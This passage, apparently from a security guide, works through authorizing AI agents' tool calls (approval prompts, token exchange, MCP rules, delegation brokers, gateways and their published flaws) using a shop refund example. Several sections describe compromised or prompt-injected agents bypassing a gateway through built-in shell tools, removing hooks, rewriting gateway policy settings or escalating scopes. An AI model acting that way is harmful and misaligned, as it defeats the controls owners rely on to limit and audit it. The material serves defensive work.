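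People can miss problems with an agent even when they feel sure of their judgment. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 participants worked with agents that an attacker had compromised, and only 8.6% noticed the deception. The researchers concluded that a good warning interrupts the work and is easy to verify. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people doing programming tasks, participants were often highly confident while missing hidden defects in an agent's work.

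Yan's results on showing people fewer prompts are mixed. People who had to approve all 18 actions in the simulated day approved 40% of the prompts for actions that went beyond their instructions. When a model screened the actions first, people saw 10 prompts and approved 46% of the same actions. Those who wrote their own rules saw about 11 prompts and approved 67% of the unrequested actions that reached them. Counting the actions their rules blocked, 60% of all the unrequested actions still ran.

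Yan recruited part of the last group later, without random assignment, and many of the actions were mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight. Still, choosing "ask" doesn't seem to make people more careful when they are asked.

Omar should therefore use fixed rules for the limits he can state in advance and save approvals for unusual or expensive calls. The gateway also needs to limit how many requests the agent can send him, merge duplicates, and stop an agent that keeps asking after he has refused. Otherwise a compromised agent could keep asking until he approves something by mistake.

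Omar might also pay more attention to a plan than to individual calls. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans they see, though often this may be because the plan is poor rather than dangerous. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that replace step-by-step prompts with one decision about a plan. But if Omar approves a plan before the agent opens the inbox, he can't yet see which orders or amounts are involved. His approval can only set limits for the gateway to enforce on each call. If a refund falls outside those limits, he must approve its exact arguments separately.

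## Whose identity should the downstream service see?

Omar lets Lena, an employee, refund up to $50. She asks the support agent to give Ann her $40 back, and the gateway approves the call. The agent then has to send the call to the shop's refund server, which records the refund and passes the payment on to the payment provider. The refund server never receives Lena's message, so the credential on the call is its only good evidence of where the request came from.

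The agent could present a key that all the shop's software shares, Lena's own login token, a credential of its own, or a new token that identifies both Lena and the agent.

| Credential on the call | What the refund server can check | What its log shows | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | That the caller holds the shop's key | The shop, for every refund | Everything the account may do, until somebody replaces the key |
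| Lena's token, forwarded unchanged | Lena's role and limit | Lena, as if she had made the call herself | Lena's access at every service that accepts the token |
| The agent's own identity | Which agent is calling and what it may do | The agent, but not who asked | The agent's permissions, until the credential expires |
| Exchanged token | Lena's limit and the agent's | Lena and the agent | The refunds Lena can make through this agent, for perhaps a minute |

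### Shared keys, forwarded tokens and agent identities

A shared key is the easiest to set up. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which 45.6% of organizations ran agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treated agents as principals in their own right. Software vendors encourage this practice. *MCPs identity crisis when security theatre meets enterprise reality* (peteski22, 2025) reproduces the setup instructions for the official Grafana and Stripe MCP servers, each of which takes a single token or secret key from its configuration.

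With a shared key, the refund server can't apply Lena's $50 limit, because requests from Omar, Lena and a nightly script all carry the same key. If a refund is wrong, Omar has to compare times in the gateway's log to find out who asked for it. Replacing a stolen key is also awkward, because every program that used the old key stops working until someone gives it the new one.

Forwarding Lena's token lets the refund server look up her limit, but the login service issued that token for the agent's application. To accept it, the refund server has to skip the audience check, which stopped the discount-code service from acting as Omar. If other services skip the check too, anyone who breaks into the refund server can collect Lena's token and use it at those services. The log also misleadingly shows Lena making the refund herself, so if the agent misread her request, the log contains no evidence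 to support her.

Forwarding also stops working outside the shop's own systems. tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026) explains that passing on a browser session works only while the agent and every tool server share the same single sign-on domain. At a partner's service, the cookie either doesn't arrive or arrives in an invalid form.

The agent can instead have a workload identity, a cryptographic identity for a running program. SPIFFE, the best-known system for this, checks properties of the program before issuing it a short-lived certificate. The refund server can then distinguish the support agent from the nightly script, and Omar can revoke one's access without affecting the other's. A workload identity is the right choice for work that no particular person requested, such as a nightly search for orders refunded twice.

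A workload identity is a poor choice for Lena's request. The agent also works for Omar, so its limit has to be high enough for him. If that limit is $200, Lena can get a $200 refund by asking the agent, unless the gateway stops her. This makes the agent a confused deputy for the shop's own staff. A workload identity also gives no protection against a hijacked agent, which still presents a genuine certificate. Otsuka and colleagues write that the certificate "authenticates the container and not the content".

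### What an exchanged token contains

Token exchange, an OAuth procedure known as RFC 8693, can produce a credential that identifies both parties. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a request in which a program hands tokens to the login service and gets a new one back. For Lena's refund, with simplified names, the agent would send:

```text
grant_type    = token-exchange
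subject_token = (Lena's token)
actor_token   = (the support agent's token)
audience      = refund-server
scope         = refunds:create
```

The login service validates both tokens, applies its own policy, and might issue this:

```json
{"iss": "shop-login",
 "sub": "lena",
 "act": {"sub": "support-agent"},
 "aud": "refund-server",
 "scope": "refunds:create",
 "exp": 1791331260}
```

Most of these fields work as they do in an ordinary access token. The subject, "sub", is the person whose authority the agent is using, and the new field, "act" for actor, names the program using it. The scope restricts the token to creating refunds, and the token expires a minute after issue, as in the standard's first example. After the usual checks on an incoming token, a careful refund server would allow only calls that satisfy all of these limits:

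```text
allowed = what Lena may do
          ∩ what the support agent may do
          ∩ what the scope covers
```

The refund server can now refuse a $60 refund for Lena even if the gateway mistakenly approved it. But "refunds:create" doesn't limit the token to $40 or to order 1182, so the token is also valid if an injected instruction makes the agent request $45 on another order.

Jones and colleagues distinguish delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity while representing Lena, from impersonation, in which the agent is "indistinguishable" from her within the rights the token grants. The actor token is optional, but if the agent sends just a subject token, the result can only be impersonation. Even if the agent sends both, the login service determines whether to include the actor in the token it issues. So a developer can adopt token exchange and still end up with a log that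 shows only Lena.

Impersonation is still better than forwarding her token, because the new token can have a narrower scope, a shorter lifetime and the right audience. It may be the only option for an old service that can't process the actor field.

The login service also has to control who may exchange which tokens. If it lets programs exchange tokens without authenticating, a thief with one of Lena's tokens can exchange it for tokens for other services. Lena's token can include a field called "may_act" that names the support agent, so the login service can refuse an exchange by any other program.

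The standard leaves most of the policy to the operator. It allows but doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one. The exchange also creates no lasting link between the two tokens. If Omar dismisses Lena and cancels her login token, an exchanged token can keep working until it expires, unless his system has a separate way to revoke it. This matters little if the token lasts a minute, but the one in the standard's delegation example lasts an hour.

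### What MCP requires and leaves open

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) rules out forwarding tokens, because its servers must reject tokens meant for anyone else. The client must name the target server when it requests a token, even if the login service ignores that field. If the service ignores it, the token may not be restricted to one server, so the protection depends on software that neither the client nor the server controls.

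The refund server usually has to call the payment provider as well. Model Context Protocol's security rules forbid an MCP server from passing on the token it received from its client, so the refund server needs a separate token from the provider's authorization server. A dishonest or compromised refund server can still misuse its own access to the provider, but the provider will reject Lena's token if it checks the token's audience.

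The rules don't specify whose identity the separate token should carry. The refund server might exchange Lena's token for one that identifies her, or obtain one in the shop's name. It could verify Lena properly when the call arrives and then call the provider as the shop without breaking any rule, but she wouldn't appear in the provider's log. peteski22, writing about the June 2025 revision, blamed this gap for the static keys in vendors' instructions. The core rules of July 2026 don't specify whose identity to use either.

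Under another rule, a proxy that uses one fixed client ID at an outside service for everyone who connects must get the user's consent for each client that registers with it dynamically. Otherwise an attacker with a stolen authorization code could obtain an access token without the user's consent.

MCP also tends to widen a client's authority during a session. If a token lacks a permission that a call needs, the server should list the missing scope in its reply, and a client acting for a user should normally request a new token. The new request should include all the permissions the client asked for before, so that it keeps the ones it still needs. An agent that began by reading orders and later issued a refund would hold both permissions for the rest of the session. An injected refund call could trigger the request for the extra permission. Whether Lena gets a chance to refuse depends on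 how the login service handles the request.

The biggest omission in the core MCP specification concerns chains of agents. Suppose the support agent hands refunds to a second agent, which calls the refund server. The specification describes a client, a server and an authorization server, but it has no rule that the second agent must get less authority than the first, and no field that records the handover. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that such chains can cross several services and organizations. MCP has optional extensions for authorization, but a server can conform to the protocol without them. The gap affects a lot of software, since the protocol's development kits get more than 400 million downloads a month (Anthropic, *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*, 2026).

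### A company gateway with four kinds of caller

*A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (Kumar, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes how one large company handles this. Its teams had built dozens of MCP servers, some with no authentication and some with one key for everybody. The company put a single gateway in front of them. The paper is an experience report, with no attack tests and no count of the calls the gateway refused.

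The July 2026 revision of MCP has binding rules for web servers that adopt its authorization scheme, so Kumar and colleagues' claim that MCP leaves authentication "entirely to the implementer" is too strong for that revision.

The gateway treats four kinds of caller differently.

| Caller | What the gateway checks | Identity under which the downstream service decides |
|---|---|---|
| A person using a client directly | The person's role for this tool | The person |
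| An agent acting for a person | The person's role, which the agent can't exceed | The person |
| An automated job with nobody present | The job's role; it can't do anything that needs a user's identity | A service account |
| A person working through a service account | Whether this person may use this account | A service account |

An automated job never receives a token that identifies a user, so a misconfigured nightly script can't read Lena's email as Lena. The job sends only its own credential to the gateway, which holds the key for the downstream service and adds it when forwarding the call.

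The last row of the table describes a situation that many shops will be in, because a payment provider often accepts only the shop's own key. Lena logs in, and her client receives a session handle while her token stays inside the gateway. When she asks for a refund, the gateway goes through these steps:

1. It looks up the session and finds Lena.
2. It checks whether Lena may act through the refund account.
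3. If she may, it attaches the account's key and forwards the call.
4. It records both Lena and the account in its log.

The check has to come before the gateway attaches the key. Otherwise, a warehouse worker who can reach the refund tool but isn't authorized to issue refunds could do anything the account allows. The provider couldn't detect this because the key is genuine. ServiceNow's flaw was similar in that an integration's credential let the person using it exercise permissions they hadn't been granted.

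The check establishes that Lena may use the account, but not that she may refund this amount. Kumar and colleagues deliberately leave decisions about particular records to the downstream service, which works well when that service receives the user's identity. Here the provider receives only the account's identity. If the account can refund $5,000, nothing enforces Lena's $50 limit. Omar could create separate accounts with different limits, or add a per-call rule at the gateway, where the request still carries Lena's identity.

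When an agent acts for a user, the gateway uses token exchange, and the company's login service adds the agent as the actor. Kumar and colleagues say the most common configuration error is to check the user's original token against the wrong audience. That token names the agent's application as its audience because it hasn't reached the gateway yet. If the login service expects the gateway's name instead, it will reject valid requests, and an administrator in a hurry might turn the check off in response.

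The design also concentrates risk, because the gateway holds users' tokens and the downstream keys. An attacker who breaks into it gains far more than he would from one badly protected server. In return, the company can revoke a departing employee's access in one place and see in one log what agents did on each user's behalf.

### Longer chains

An exchanged token can record several handovers. If the support agent passes Ann's refund to a refunds agent, the login service can nest one actor inside another:

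```json
{"sub": "lena",
 "act": {"sub": "refunds-agent",
         "act": {"sub": "support-agent"}}}
```

The outer actor is the current one, and the inner actor came before it. The login service's signature prevents anyone from editing the list of actors afterwards. But the agents haven't each signed their own step, so the refund server has to trust that the login service recorded every handover. Kumar and colleagues describe the result as a complete and cryptographically bound trail, but it is complete only if the login service did record them all.

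Under Jones and colleagues' standard, the refund server also can't base its decision on the whole list. It may use only the token's main claims and the current actor, because earlier actors are "informational only". Suppose Omar learns that the support agent is compromised. The server can log that agent's part in the request, but it can't use the nested entry as a reason to refuse the refund. Omar would need to revoke the token or get the chain from another source.

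A record of delegation also doesn't determine whether a call should be allowed, which is why tokens in the style of the Agent Identity Protocol blocked nothing on their own in Kodathala's ablation.

### Eight requirements and four frameworks

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, assume that an attacker fully controls what an agent's model produces. They consider four dangers: an agent that misuses permissions it properly holds, a stolen token, injected text that gets an agent more permission than its task needs, and a compromised sub-agent with excessive authority. From these they derive eight requirements.

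| Requirement | What it would mean for Lena's refund |
|---|---|
| Provenance | Cryptographic evidence connects the refunds agent's authority to Lena |
| Attenuation | The refunds agent can't get more authority than the support agent had |
| Sender-bound credentials | A copied token doesn't work from another program |
| Short life | The token expires soon after the refund |
| Key rotation | The system replaces each program's keys automatically |
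| Revocation | Withdrawing Lena's permission quickly stops every token derived from it |
| Audit | A log that nobody can secretly alter links the refund to the whole chain |
| Enforcement outside the model | A separate program decides whether each call runs |

They consider the last one essential, since a hijacked model that controls access will simply grant it.

They then examined three frameworks for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, along with MCP's authorization rules. They report that the frameworks meet none of the requirements by default and that MCP partially meets some of them. MCP requires each token to be issued for a single server, which limits what someone can do with a stolen token, but it provides neither attenuation nor a record of delegation between agents.

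Dantuluri and Sundi's evidence varies in strength. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the MCP specification. Their two tables are also inconsistent about MCP. In one, it gets partial credit for key rotation and revocation and none for audit, while in the other it gets the reverse. The general finding is plausible, and for LangGraph it matches Mellafe Zuvic's audit, but the individual ratings are judgments. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that none of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system.

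### A broker that narrows authority

Dantuluri and Sundi also wrote a broker, about 160 lines of Python, that stands between agents and tools. In the shop it would work roughly like this. Lena's login produces a token for the support agent. When the support agent delegates the refund, it asks the broker for a second token, which adds restrictions such as "order 1182 only" and names the refunds agent as its holder. Each tool call goes to the broker, which verifies the token and its holder, checks the restrictions, and records the chain. If A(x) is the set of calls that x can make, then:

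```text
A(refunds agent) ⊆ A(support agent) ⊆ A(Lena's grant)
```

An agent can ask for more restrictions but can't remove one, because the broker signs the list. Macaroons and Biscuit, two other token designs, let any holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer. That would suit an agent that has to delegate while the broker is unreachable.

One experiment measured the damage a compromised sub-agent could do in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions, using 2,000 random delegation scenarios. The sub-agent could reach every action in every scenario with a shared bearer token, but an average of only 1.5 actions with the broker.

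The size of that difference is very weak evidence of what a real company would see. The bearer token allowed everything because the researchers set it up that way, and 1.5 is just the average size of the tasks they generated. Dantuluri and Sundi put less weight on the ratio than on their finding that the sub-agent's reach depends on its task and doesn't grow with the company's systems. That is a real advantage of attenuation, but it follows from the definition, so the test mainly shows that the program works as intended.

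The security tests need similar caution. The broker resisted 11 attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. Guessing a valid signature is practically impossible, so the second result mostly rules out gross programming errors. The tests didn't use a live model, and the researchers haven't released the code or connected the broker to any of the frameworks they examined. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles, though the results come from the separate test program.

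They report that the broker blocks all four dangers, including misuse of permissions that an agent properly holds. But it can block that misuse only when the misuse goes beyond the restrictions. The remaining 1.5 actions may include the one the attacker wants. For example, if Lena asks about order 1182 and the refunds agent has a token for a $40 refund on that order, an injected instruction to pay it immediately would pass every check.

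A decision took about 2.6 microseconds and an exchange about 5.4 on a laptop, excluding network delay, so speed isn't a serious objection. Running the broker and issuing an identity to every program is the larger burden.

### When the binding fails

A sender-bound token works only for the program that received it. That program has to prove its identity, for example with a certificate on the connection. If an attacker finds the refunds agent's token in an old log file, he can't use it from his own machine.

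An attacker who also steals the refunds agent's workload identity can use the stolen token. Dantuluri and Sundi tested this case, and the token worked. They say the design assumes this theft won't happen, which seems fair, since any system that recognizes programs by their keys has the same limit. Operators should therefore keep the key out of logs and backups, which can be stolen.

Binding protects against an outsider who steals a token. A hijacked agent already has its own token and identity, so Omar also needs attenuation to limit what the agent can do.

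Authority can also become unsafe after somebody has properly granted it. Suppose the support agent delegates a refund at 10:00 with a token that lasts ten minutes, and at 10:02 a monitor reports that a hostile email had taken the support agent over. The refunds agent's token is still valid and sufficiently narrow. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, propose separating the most an agent could ever do under its delegation, D, from what it may do right now, E(t):

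```text
E(t) ⊆ D
```

A report about any agent in a chain can shrink E(t) for that piece of work without affecting unrelated work. Reports can travel up and down the chain, so if a sub-agent reads hostile text, the system can reassess what its parent is doing. If a required report is missing or out of date, the system denies the call by default.

The proposal depends on detecting the compromise, which Khan and Syed treat as a separate problem. It also requires a decision based on earlier agents in the chain, but the token exchange standard doesn't allow the nested actor list to be used for that. Khan and Syed support the model with worked examples and leave evaluation for later. For a small organization, tokens that expire within a minute would give much of the same protection with a much simpler system.

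### Where standards stand

Token exchange is a finished internet standard, so Omar can already use it for one agent acting for one person. For longer chains, engineers are still proposing how tokens should work. Some of these proposals are Internet-Drafts, which individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) without its endorsement.

In the April draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) argues that existing standards lack a consistent way to represent an actor across different kinds of token. The draft separates three identities that developers often merge: the registered application, the person who authorized the work, and the actor doing it. In the shop, those could be the chat app, Lena and the refunds agent. The draft would also label the type of actor, so that a service could apply different rules to a person and a program.

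Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that token exchange has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or validating an actor chain across several exchanges. Their June draft offers six profiles, which differ partly in how much of the chain they disclose. The choice of profile affects privacy, because the payment provider may need to know that Lena authorized a refund but not the name of every program the shop runs. The two drafts expire on November 1 and December 17, 2026, unless they are renewed.

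Otsuka and colleagues reached a similar assessment in April after reviewing about 80 sources. They found that OAuth handles a single handover well but lacks a way to link several, and that no standard covers an agent's full lifecycle from enrolment to accountability. They also describe AIMS, a broader IETF draft on agent identity whose security sections were still unfinished.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, for the institute's cybersecurity center. NIST (2026) asked for comments by April 2 on how to identify and authorize agents, audit their actions and limit prompt injection. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for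 Agent Identity*, a conference listing that also mentions a planned demonstration project. NIST has since released a summary of the comments. On its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST says it will publish material and review feedback on a rolling basis.

On May 1, six cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* (CISA, 2026). The joint guidance is for organizations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents (A&O Shearman, *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, 2026).

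Until a common format exists, the programs in a chain need to agree on what a nested actor means. This is fairly easy if Omar runs them all under one login service, but much harder if the refunds agent belongs to another company. In that case, he can end the chain at his own gateway. The gateway would verify Lena and the agent, check the refund against her limit, and call the outside service under an account that can do little besides request refunds. It should also attach a reference number to the call, so he can match the outside service's record of the payment to his own record of who asked for it.

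## Does the gateway see every call, and read it correctly?

Omar's gateway can enforce Lena's $50 limit only if her refund request passes through it and it interprets the request the same way as the service that carries it out. If either condition fails, a refund over the limit can go through even though every identity check and argument rule is correct.

### Calls that go around the gateway

Kodathala connected his gateway to two agent runtimes but left on their built-in tools for running commands, handling files and fetching web pages. The model used those tools to perform the sensitive action without going through the gateway. This can happen even when a model isn't trying to avoid the gateway, because it picks a tool that seems to suit the task, and a shell can be used for almost any task.

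In Omar's shop, the payment key might be in a file on the agent's machine. The agent could then read the file and issue a refund by calling the payment provider with a shell command. The gateway's log would not show the refund, so a clean log is poor evidence that an agent is behaving well. Kodathala reports an observation and doesn't estimate how often models bypass the gateway, but an attacker who can steer the model needs only one way around it.

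aiAuthZ's default mode has a related weakness. The gateway only returns a verdict, and the runtime makes the call. A denial arrives as a protocol error so that the runtime can't mistake it for a result, but a compromised runtime could ignore it. In an optional mode, the gateway forwards permitted calls itself.

Kodathala offers three remedies, which he ranks from weakest to strongest.

1. **A configuration check.** A program reads the configuration files of common runtimes and reports a failure if the gateway is registered alongside built-in tools that overlap with it. In his test, it passed a locked-down installation and failed one with the tools left on. He advises running it automatically with every software change, since somebody can switch a tool back on after setup.
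2. **A network restriction.** The agent runs on an internal network whose only route out leads to the gateway, and it has no access to the host machine's files. The built-in shell still works, but it can't reach the payment provider.
3. **Credentials held only by the gateway.** The agent writes a placeholder where the payment key should go. The gateway substitutes the real key after it has allowed the call.

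The first two remedies require Omar to find and close every route around the gateway. With the third, a route he has missed is of little use, because a call that takes it reaches the payment provider without a key, and the provider already refuses any call without one.

This works only for actions that need a secret. The agent could still delete files on its own machine, or send the customer list to a web address that doesn't require a key, so Omar needs the network restriction as well. He should also replace the payment key when he moves it to the gateway, because otherwise an old copy in a forgotten settings file would still work.

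Security Boulevard's *Why MCP Gateways are a Bad Idea (and What to Do Instead)* (2026) recommends instead putting the check inside the runtime as a hook, a function that runs before each tool call. A hook can presumably cover the built-in tools too. It also has access to more of the agent's behavior than a gateway, which receives isolated calls, and there is no central machine whose failure stops everything.

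Kodathala objects that a permission system inside a compromised process is compromised too. He cites a 2025 flaw in a popular coding agent's hooks, which allowed configuration planted in a code repository to run when the agent opened the repository. Whether his objection holds depends on what the attacker can reach. If the attacker can only influence what the model proposes, a hook should stop the call. But if the agent has a shell that can edit the runtime's files, the attacker may be able to get the model to remove the hook first.

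### When the gateway and the service read a request differently

Suppose the agent looks up orders with a tool called find_orders, and the gateway turns each call into a web request to the shop's order system. Lena asks for orders of a product called "Cups&Saucers". The gateway checks the name against the catalog, approves the search, and pastes the name into the request's web address.

```text
gateway approves:    search for "Cups&Saucers"
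gateway sends:       /orders?product=Cups&Saucers
service performs:    search for "Cups"

correct request:     /orders?product=Cups%26Saucers
```

In a web address, "&" starts a new parameter, so the order system reads the product as "Cups", followed by an empty parameter called "Saucers". Writing the "&" as "%26" keeps the product name in one piece. Lena only gets the wrong list of orders, but an attacker could use the text after the "&" to set an option the tool was not meant to offer.

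*Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway* (Guan, 2026) examines three places where agentgateway's view of an operation can differ from what the service receives. Agentgateway is an open-source gateway that carries tool calls, model requests and messages between agents. Guan leads security at Wyze Labs, and the foundation that hosts agentgateway published his study.

The first is the translation of tool calls into web requests. An earlier researcher, known as spacewander, tested four gateways written in different languages and found that all four let tool arguments alter other parts of the request. Agentgateway 0.12.0 encodes the argument values properly and accepts only the headers listed in the service's description. The flaw affected only operators who used the translation feature, according to GCVE's *GHSA-V2X6-WWFW-R2RQ* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability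 database.

The second concerns long requests. Gateways limit how much of a request they hold in memory. Before version 1.4.0, agentgateway gave its policy only the first part of an oversized request, with no sign that the rest was missing, and then forwarded the whole request. A rule against forbidden text would miss it if it came after the cutoff. Version 1.4.0 gives rules the full text only when all of it fits within the limit, and provides the opening part under a separate name.

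After the fix, a rule that needs the full text fails on an oversized request. The effect of that failure depends on how the operator phrased the rule, and may not be what the operator intended.

| Omar's rule | Effect when the request is too large to inspect |
|---|---|
| Deny if the request names a blocked account | The rule fails and doesn't stop the request |
| Allow only if the request names an approved account | The rule fails and the request stops |

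The documentation recommends the second form when a failure has to block the request. Omar could easily write the first form and see it pass every test he runs with short requests.

The third mismatch involved sessions. Guan set up two gateway routes, one to a sensitive server with a policy that denied everything, and one to another server with a policy that allowed everything. A client could still open a session on the sensitive route. When the client then used that session's identifier on the permissive route, agentgateway applied the permissive policy but sent the call over the existing connection to the sensitive server.

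Agentgateway's developers confirmed the problem, which affected gateways with several servers on different routes, and rated its severity 8.1 out of 10. Version 1.4.0 records which server each session belongs to and rejects a request that selects another. MCP's July 2026 revision has no sessions, so it avoids this problem but not the other two. Gateways that accept older clients still need the check.

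Adding a second gateway can introduce a new mismatch. Field names in MCP messages are case-sensitive, so a server that expects "name" should ignore "Name". GitLab's *GHSA-4gph-2hhr-5mwg* (2026) describes how Envoy AI Gateway accepted both, took the tool's name from the wrong one, and put it in a new, valid request. An earlier gateway could therefore have approved one tool while the server ran another. The advisory rates the flaw's severity as low, at 3.7, perhaps because the flaw does harm only where an earlier gateway checks the call. Version 0.6.0 fixes it.

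OpenClaw had a similar fault in its web paths. According to GCVE's *GHSA-8J2W-6FMM-M587* (2026), its gateway required a login only if a path matched the protected one exactly, while a plugin could convert the path to a standard spelling before using it. A request with a differently spelled path could therefore reach the plugin without a login. OpenClaw's developers fixed this in version 2026.2.26, but GitLab's *GHSA-v865-p3gq-hw6m* (2026) records another form of the bypass that used more deeply encoded paths, which the security firm Miggo (2026) lists as fixed in version 2026.3.2.

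A gateway should convert each request to a standard form once, refuse any request that can still be read in two ways, and apply its policy to the exact request it is about to send. Blocking odd spellings one at a time won't keep up with new ones.

### Remote MCP servers on the open internet

A gateway gives no protection against someone who can directly reach the server behind it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, measured how many servers are exposed this way.

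They searched FOFA and Shodan, which index machines on the public internet, for signs of MCP and found 28,715 candidates. They then sent each one MCP's opening message and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these by hand and found one mistake.

| How the server authenticates callers | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
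| A fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined in a random sample were tests or demonstrations, so the 40.55% figure doesn't measure how many servers leak secrets. But one was a company's internal customer database, which let anyone query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. The total probably also includes some duplicates, since the researchers later discarded 387 redundant entries from a group of 1,118.

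If Omar's refund server were among the open ones, an attacker could call it without going through the gateway. Keeping the credentials on the gateway wouldn't prevent this, because the server accepts calls without them. The server itself has to reject callers that can't prove who they are.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the logins of servers that use OAuth. An OAuth login usually goes like this:

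1. The client application registers with the login service and gives a return address. Many MCP servers let any application do this automatically, which is called dynamic client registration.
2. The user logs in through a browser and approves the application.
3. The login service sends a one-time code to the return address.
4. The client exchanges the code for an access token.

An extra protection called PKCE ties the second step to the fourth. The client generates a random value and sends only a hash of it at the start. It must send the value itself when it exchanges the code, so a thief who has only the code can't use it.

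The researchers recorded the traffic of a real MCP client, reconstructed each login from it, and looked for missing protections. They also sent altered requests to test whether the server accepted them. They used their own accounts for this and stopped before any real takeover. Their software raised 379 alerts, of which they confirmed 325 by hand. They sorted the flaws into nine types in four categories.

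| Category | What goes wrong | Servers affected, of 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic client registration | The service accepts any return address from an anonymous application, or accepts an application that never registered | 115 |
| Clients that can't keep a secret | PKCE is missing or weak, or the approval page hides the return address | 102 |
| Ordinary OAuth mistakes | The service doesn't check the return address at login, protects poorly against forged logins, or accepts a code twice | 34 |
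| Delegated authorization | The server logs in to a further service without PKCE, or lets an attacker alter the return details it passes along | 18 |

All 119 servers had at least one flaw, and the flaws can combine. One server accepted a substituted return address and didn't require PKCE, so an attacker who persuaded a user to click a link and approve the request could have taken over that user's account.

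The 119 are far from a random sample, though. Zhou and colleagues tested only servers with automatic registration, and they had to leave out 316 that strict company access controls protected. Those were presumably among the better-defended ones. The most common flaw, in 114 servers, was accepting any return address from an anonymous application. This is close to what open registration is meant to allow, and it becomes dangerous only when a user follows an attacker's link and approves the request. It is still a real problem. Nine of the flaws the researchers reported received entries in the public CVE list, and seven of those were of this type. (The paper's counts for the nine types add up to 335, ten more than its stated total, so the exact numbers need some caution.)

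Zhou and colleagues suggest restricting return addresses, refusing logins without PKCE, and always showing the user where the code will go. A gateway can't easily replace these protections. If an attacker gets a valid token for Lena through a faulty login, the gateway will identify him as Lena.

### Flaws in the gateways themselves

A gateway can also have bugs. Kuadrant's MCP Gateway had an internal path for opening connections that skipped session validation and the filter on permitted tools. According to GCVE's *GHSA-G53W-W6MJ-HRPP* (2026), only a shared value protected this path. One default value was in the source code, and in other installations the gateway derived the value from an identifier that wasn't secret. The advisory rates the flaw critical and lists versions up to 0.6.1 as affected.

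OpenClaw's advisories from 2026 include several failures of the same general kind, in which the right check existed but didn't apply.

- The gateway could skip its check of a device's identity when a login token was present but not yet validated (OSV's *GHSA-rv39-79c4-7459* (2026), rated 9.8).
- A login method based on forwarded headers, which was meant for one interface, also worked on other routes (OSV's *GHSA-hff7-ccv5-52f8* (2026)).
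- Revoked tokens kept working after an operator replaced them, because the gateway read its credentials only at startup (OSV's *CVE-2026-43585* (2026)).

The first flaw was less serious for a careful operator than it sounds. OpenClaw's guidance is to make the gateway reachable only from a trusted network, and Averlon's *GHSA-rv39-79c4-7459* explains that outsiders typically can't exploit the flaw in that case. But a private network doesn't always help. Because of another flaw, OpenClaw's control page accepted a gateway address from a link and sent the stored token there. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) notes that the attack worked even on a gateway that accepted connections only from its own machine, because the victim's browser was on that machine. The attacker could then change the sandbox settings and the rules on tools.

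A flaw published in May let the model change such rules. OpenClaw gives agents a tool for adjusting the gateway's settings, and its developers kept a list of settings the model must not change. As they added new settings, they left some sensitive ones off the list. A model under an attacker's influence could therefore rewrite policy controls or change how the gateway forwards credentials, and the changes would survive a restart. According to OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), version 2026.4.23 replaced that list with a short list of settings the model may change, and it rejects changes to any others. Only the owner could use the tool, but the advisory still rates the flaw as high severity because OpenClaw doesn't treat the model as a trusted principal, even when it is working for the owner.

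### The gateway as a target

Moving every secret to the gateway is the best way to stop agents from bypassing it, but doing so concentrates risk there, as in the company gateway that Kumar and colleagues describe. Kodathala acknowledges that an attacker who fully controls the gateway's host defeats his design.

Attackers have noticed gateways such as LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that companies use mainly to reach language models from different developers. It can hold the keys for all of them. To check a caller's key, LiteLLM pasted the key into a database query, the classic mistake behind SQL injection. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, an attacker without an account could read the gateway's database and possibly change it, which could give access to the credentials the gateway manages. The flaw's severity score is 9.3, and version 1.83.7 fixes it.

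The security firm Sysdig reported that attempts to exploit the LiteLLM flaw began about 36 hours after its publication, according to ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM* (2026). The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on May 8 and set a May 11 deadline for action. An operator who updates the gateway once a month would probably have installed the fix well after these attempts began. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* reports that CISA later confirmed attacks on a second LiteLLM flaw.

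The usual reply is that the keys have to be stored somewhere, and without a gateway they would be on the machines that run agents, which process text from strangers all day. An operator can also patch one gateway in an afternoon, while patching dozens of separate servers might take weeks. These are fair arguments for having a gateway, but they don't justify giving it keys with unlimited permissions. A thief who steals the key to the account Omar's gateway uses can do far less with it if that account can only refund past orders to their original cards.

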